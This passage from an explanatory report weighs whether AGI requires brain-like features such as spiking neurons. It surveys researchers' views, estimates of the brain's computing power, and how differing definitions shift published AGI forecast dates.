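Transformers have since scaled on other hardware. Agüera y Arcas says they took off because they have no recurrent connections, so developers can train them in parallel. In this case, leaving out a feature of the brain made it easier to reach the scale the neuroscientist wanted from brain-like chips.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025), which draws on a survey of 475 people. Of the respondents, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). In the survey, 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

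Opinion in the survey strongly supports Step 4, but the question was not about when AGI would arrive. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find whatever else is needed within a few years. The survey also came before most of the recent results on abstraction puzzles.

The respondents' doubts appear to have been about abilities, not spikes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. It also reports that 60 percent of respondents predicted that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. Symbolic methods work with explicit rules and concepts, and an ordinary program can run them without simulating any neurons.

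### What different researchers think is missing

#### Agüera y Arcas

Agüera y Arcas thinks current models already have general intelligence. They can write poems, analyse stories and apply a concept the user has just invented, without separate training for each task. He calls their abilities "jagged", meaning models are very good at some things people find hard and bad at some things people find easy. He also complains that critics treat one wrong answer as proof that a model lacks an ability, when they would never judge a person this way.

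His claim is mainly about breadth. A model could handle an enormous range of tasks and still do worse than people on most of them, so one can accept his examples without agreeing that AGI already exists under this report's definition.

He sees no "magic key" in the transformer and thinks other large networks, including recurrent ones, would work much the same way. In his view, a transformer with a complete enough record of its past can compute anything a recurrent network can, but recurrence would make it far more efficient. John Gabrieli Buchet, who interviewed him, replied that two networks can be equivalent in theory and still learn different things in practice.

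Agüera y Arcas still expects AI to benefit from neuroscience, and he would most like to know what learning rule the brain uses. He mentions a recent proposal that the brain learns by changing the thickness of myelin, the insulation around axons. This changes how fast spikes travel and so the order in which they reach the next neuron. If the proposal is right, spike timing matters to biological learning, but a machine might learn another way.

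#### Hawkins and Ahmad

Ahmad thinks transformers are not intelligent in the way a three-year-old is. He and Hawkins base their view on the cortex, which they say consists of about 100,000 similar columns with perhaps 50,000 neurons each. In their theory, every column builds its own model of the world from a small part of the input, such as signals from one patch of skin, and suggests movements. Something like a vote among the columns then produces a shared interpretation.

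Ahmad names two things that transformers lack. The first is continuous learning. People learn new facts all the time without disturbing most of what they already know. He cites a study of adult mice in which about 30 percent of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared every four days while a similar number of new ones formed. He suspects that the brain keeps making speculative connections and drops the useless ones. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* similarly notes that people can respond differently after a single experience, while retraining a model to permanently learn something new is expensive.

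The second is a loop between sensing and acting. Doug Burger of Microsoft Research asked whether one could record everything a person senses in a day and use it to train 100,000 small transformers. Ahmad replied that a fixed recording would not be enough. A recording of what a hand feels as it moves left along a table does not contain what it would have felt if the system had moved it right. The system therefore needs an environment that responds to its actions, though Ahmad says a simulated one would do.

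Ahmad does not list spikes as a missing piece, and he calls the gap "bridgeable". Hawkins's 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* names four features that intelligent machines need: continuous learning, learning through movement, many models of each thing, and knowledge stored in reference frames, which work somewhat like maps. None of these requires spikes, although both men think AI may need a very different design. Nicolò Fusi, also of Microsoft Research, disagreed with Ahmad about current models. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a variety of environments, and by that definition he considers the models intelligent, but unevenly so.

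#### Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expects AGI to use learning algorithms like the brain's, but he does not expect engineers to copy its neurons. He has estimated a less than 10 percent chance that the first specialized chip able to run a human-level algorithm will use spikes. He was not comfortable going below 1 percent and said the number was not based on much.

He also suggested that spiking neurons may be badly suited to the algorithms behind human intelligence. He argued that evolution was limited to the cells available, while an engineer can use fast serial processors. Nobody knows whether spiking neurons are a poor fit for these algorithms, but the brain's use of spikes is consistent with that possibility.

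Byrnes doubts that today's language models will scale to the most powerful forms of AI. In 2025 he argued that once researchers find the missing learning algorithm, very capable systems could follow quickly. He therefore accepts a version of Step 4 but thinks it gives reason to expect a sudden change, possibly still some years away.

#### The neuromorphic position

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia, connects spikes to AGI more directly. It presents sparse communication by spikes, changeable synapses and the combination of several senses as "design principles" for future AGI systems. The four main challenges it identifies are combining spiking dynamics with large pretrained models, getting systems to keep learning without forgetting, connecting language with physical experience,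 and building in ethical safeguards.

A design principle can be useful without being necessary. Shankar and colleagues also write that attention in transformers mirrors processes in the brain. If so, engineers have reproduced some of what the brain does without spikes, which weakens the case that they need spikes for the rest.

#### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton once suggested that understanding spikes might lead to smarter systems, but he has more recently emphasized the advantages of digital computers over the "mortal" analog ones described earlier. In talks since 2023, he has said that digital intelligence may be better because many identical copies can learn from different data and share the results.

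For example, suppose two copies of a model, each with a trillion weights, are trained on different books. The copies can then be combined by averaging the changes to their weights. At 16 bits per weight, this means sending 16 trillion bits from one copy to the other. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* cites an estimate that people act and communicate at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, the same transfer would take about 50,000 years. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of those bits carry little useful knowledge, but people have no comparable way to copy what they know. On this view, the brain's analog signals save energy but make knowledge harder to share, and a machine may be better without them.

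### How neuron detail affects estimates of the brain's computing power

Some people try to predict when AGI will become possible by estimating the brain's computing power. That estimate depends heavily on how much computation each neuron does.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith published a long study of this question for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts spikes as they arrive at synapses. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses that each receive between 0.1 and 1 spike a second, there are 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each one gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* uses a simpler version with 0.7 spikes a second and one operation per arrival. (It prints the number of synapses as 500 billion, but its result requires 500 trillion.)

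The range grows if a neuron does more than add up its inputs. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London made a detailed simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex and trained conventional networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulation, whose effect depends on the cell's voltage, a single hidden layer was enough.

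A network like theirs does very roughly 10 million operations for each simulated millisecond. If every neuron in the brain needed one, the total would approach 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. But the size of the first network that works is not the smallest size possible. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, using memory units that leak at different rates. The table shows what these choices imply for 86 billion neurons:

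| What the estimate assumes | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One operation for each spike at 500 trillion synapses | 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, 5 operations per millisecond | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Neurons with detailed equations for the spike itself, 1,200 operations per millisecond | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Spieler's model, about 20,000 operations per millisecond | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
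| Beniaguev's network, 10 million operations per millisecond | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The second and third rows leave out the work of delivering spikes across synapses.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, and he put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10 percent. He added that the right software might be very hard to create.

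These two figures differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every two and a half years, closing that gap would take 50 years. Someone who thinks AGI requires a copy of every neuron could therefore move their forecast by decades after changing their mind about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites matter much less to the forecast of someone who expects a machine to do the same tasks without copying the brain.

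Estimates of a brain's size as a network have the same problem. Ahmad treats each synapse as roughly one parameter, which gives the cortex about 70 trillion parameters. If groups of synapses combine their inputs in complicated ways, that estimate may be too low.

### AGI forecasts and their definitions

Small changes in a definition can move a forecast by more than most arguments about the brain would. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, asking some questions about machines that could do any task and others about machines that could do any occupation. According to a forum post, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*, the combined forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every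 occupation.

Two newer sources use other definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a short list of tests, and a "first general AI system", which must also control a robot. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey from that spring that used a more demanding standard and also included superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

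| Source | What has to exist | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines that can do any task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines that can do any occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
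| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The forecasts also come from different groups of people, so definitions do not explain all the differences between them.

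None of these definitions mentions spikes, noise or the physical makeup of the system. Some forecasters may still have chosen later dates because they think AI needs to become more brain-like, but the published medians don't show whether they did.

The details of how neurons work have a more direct effect on forecasts that start from the brain's computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used a figure of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain as a starting point for estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. A much higher figure would have made many of her forecast dates later. But she used the brain to estimate the size of the task, and assumed that developers could train conventional networks to do it.
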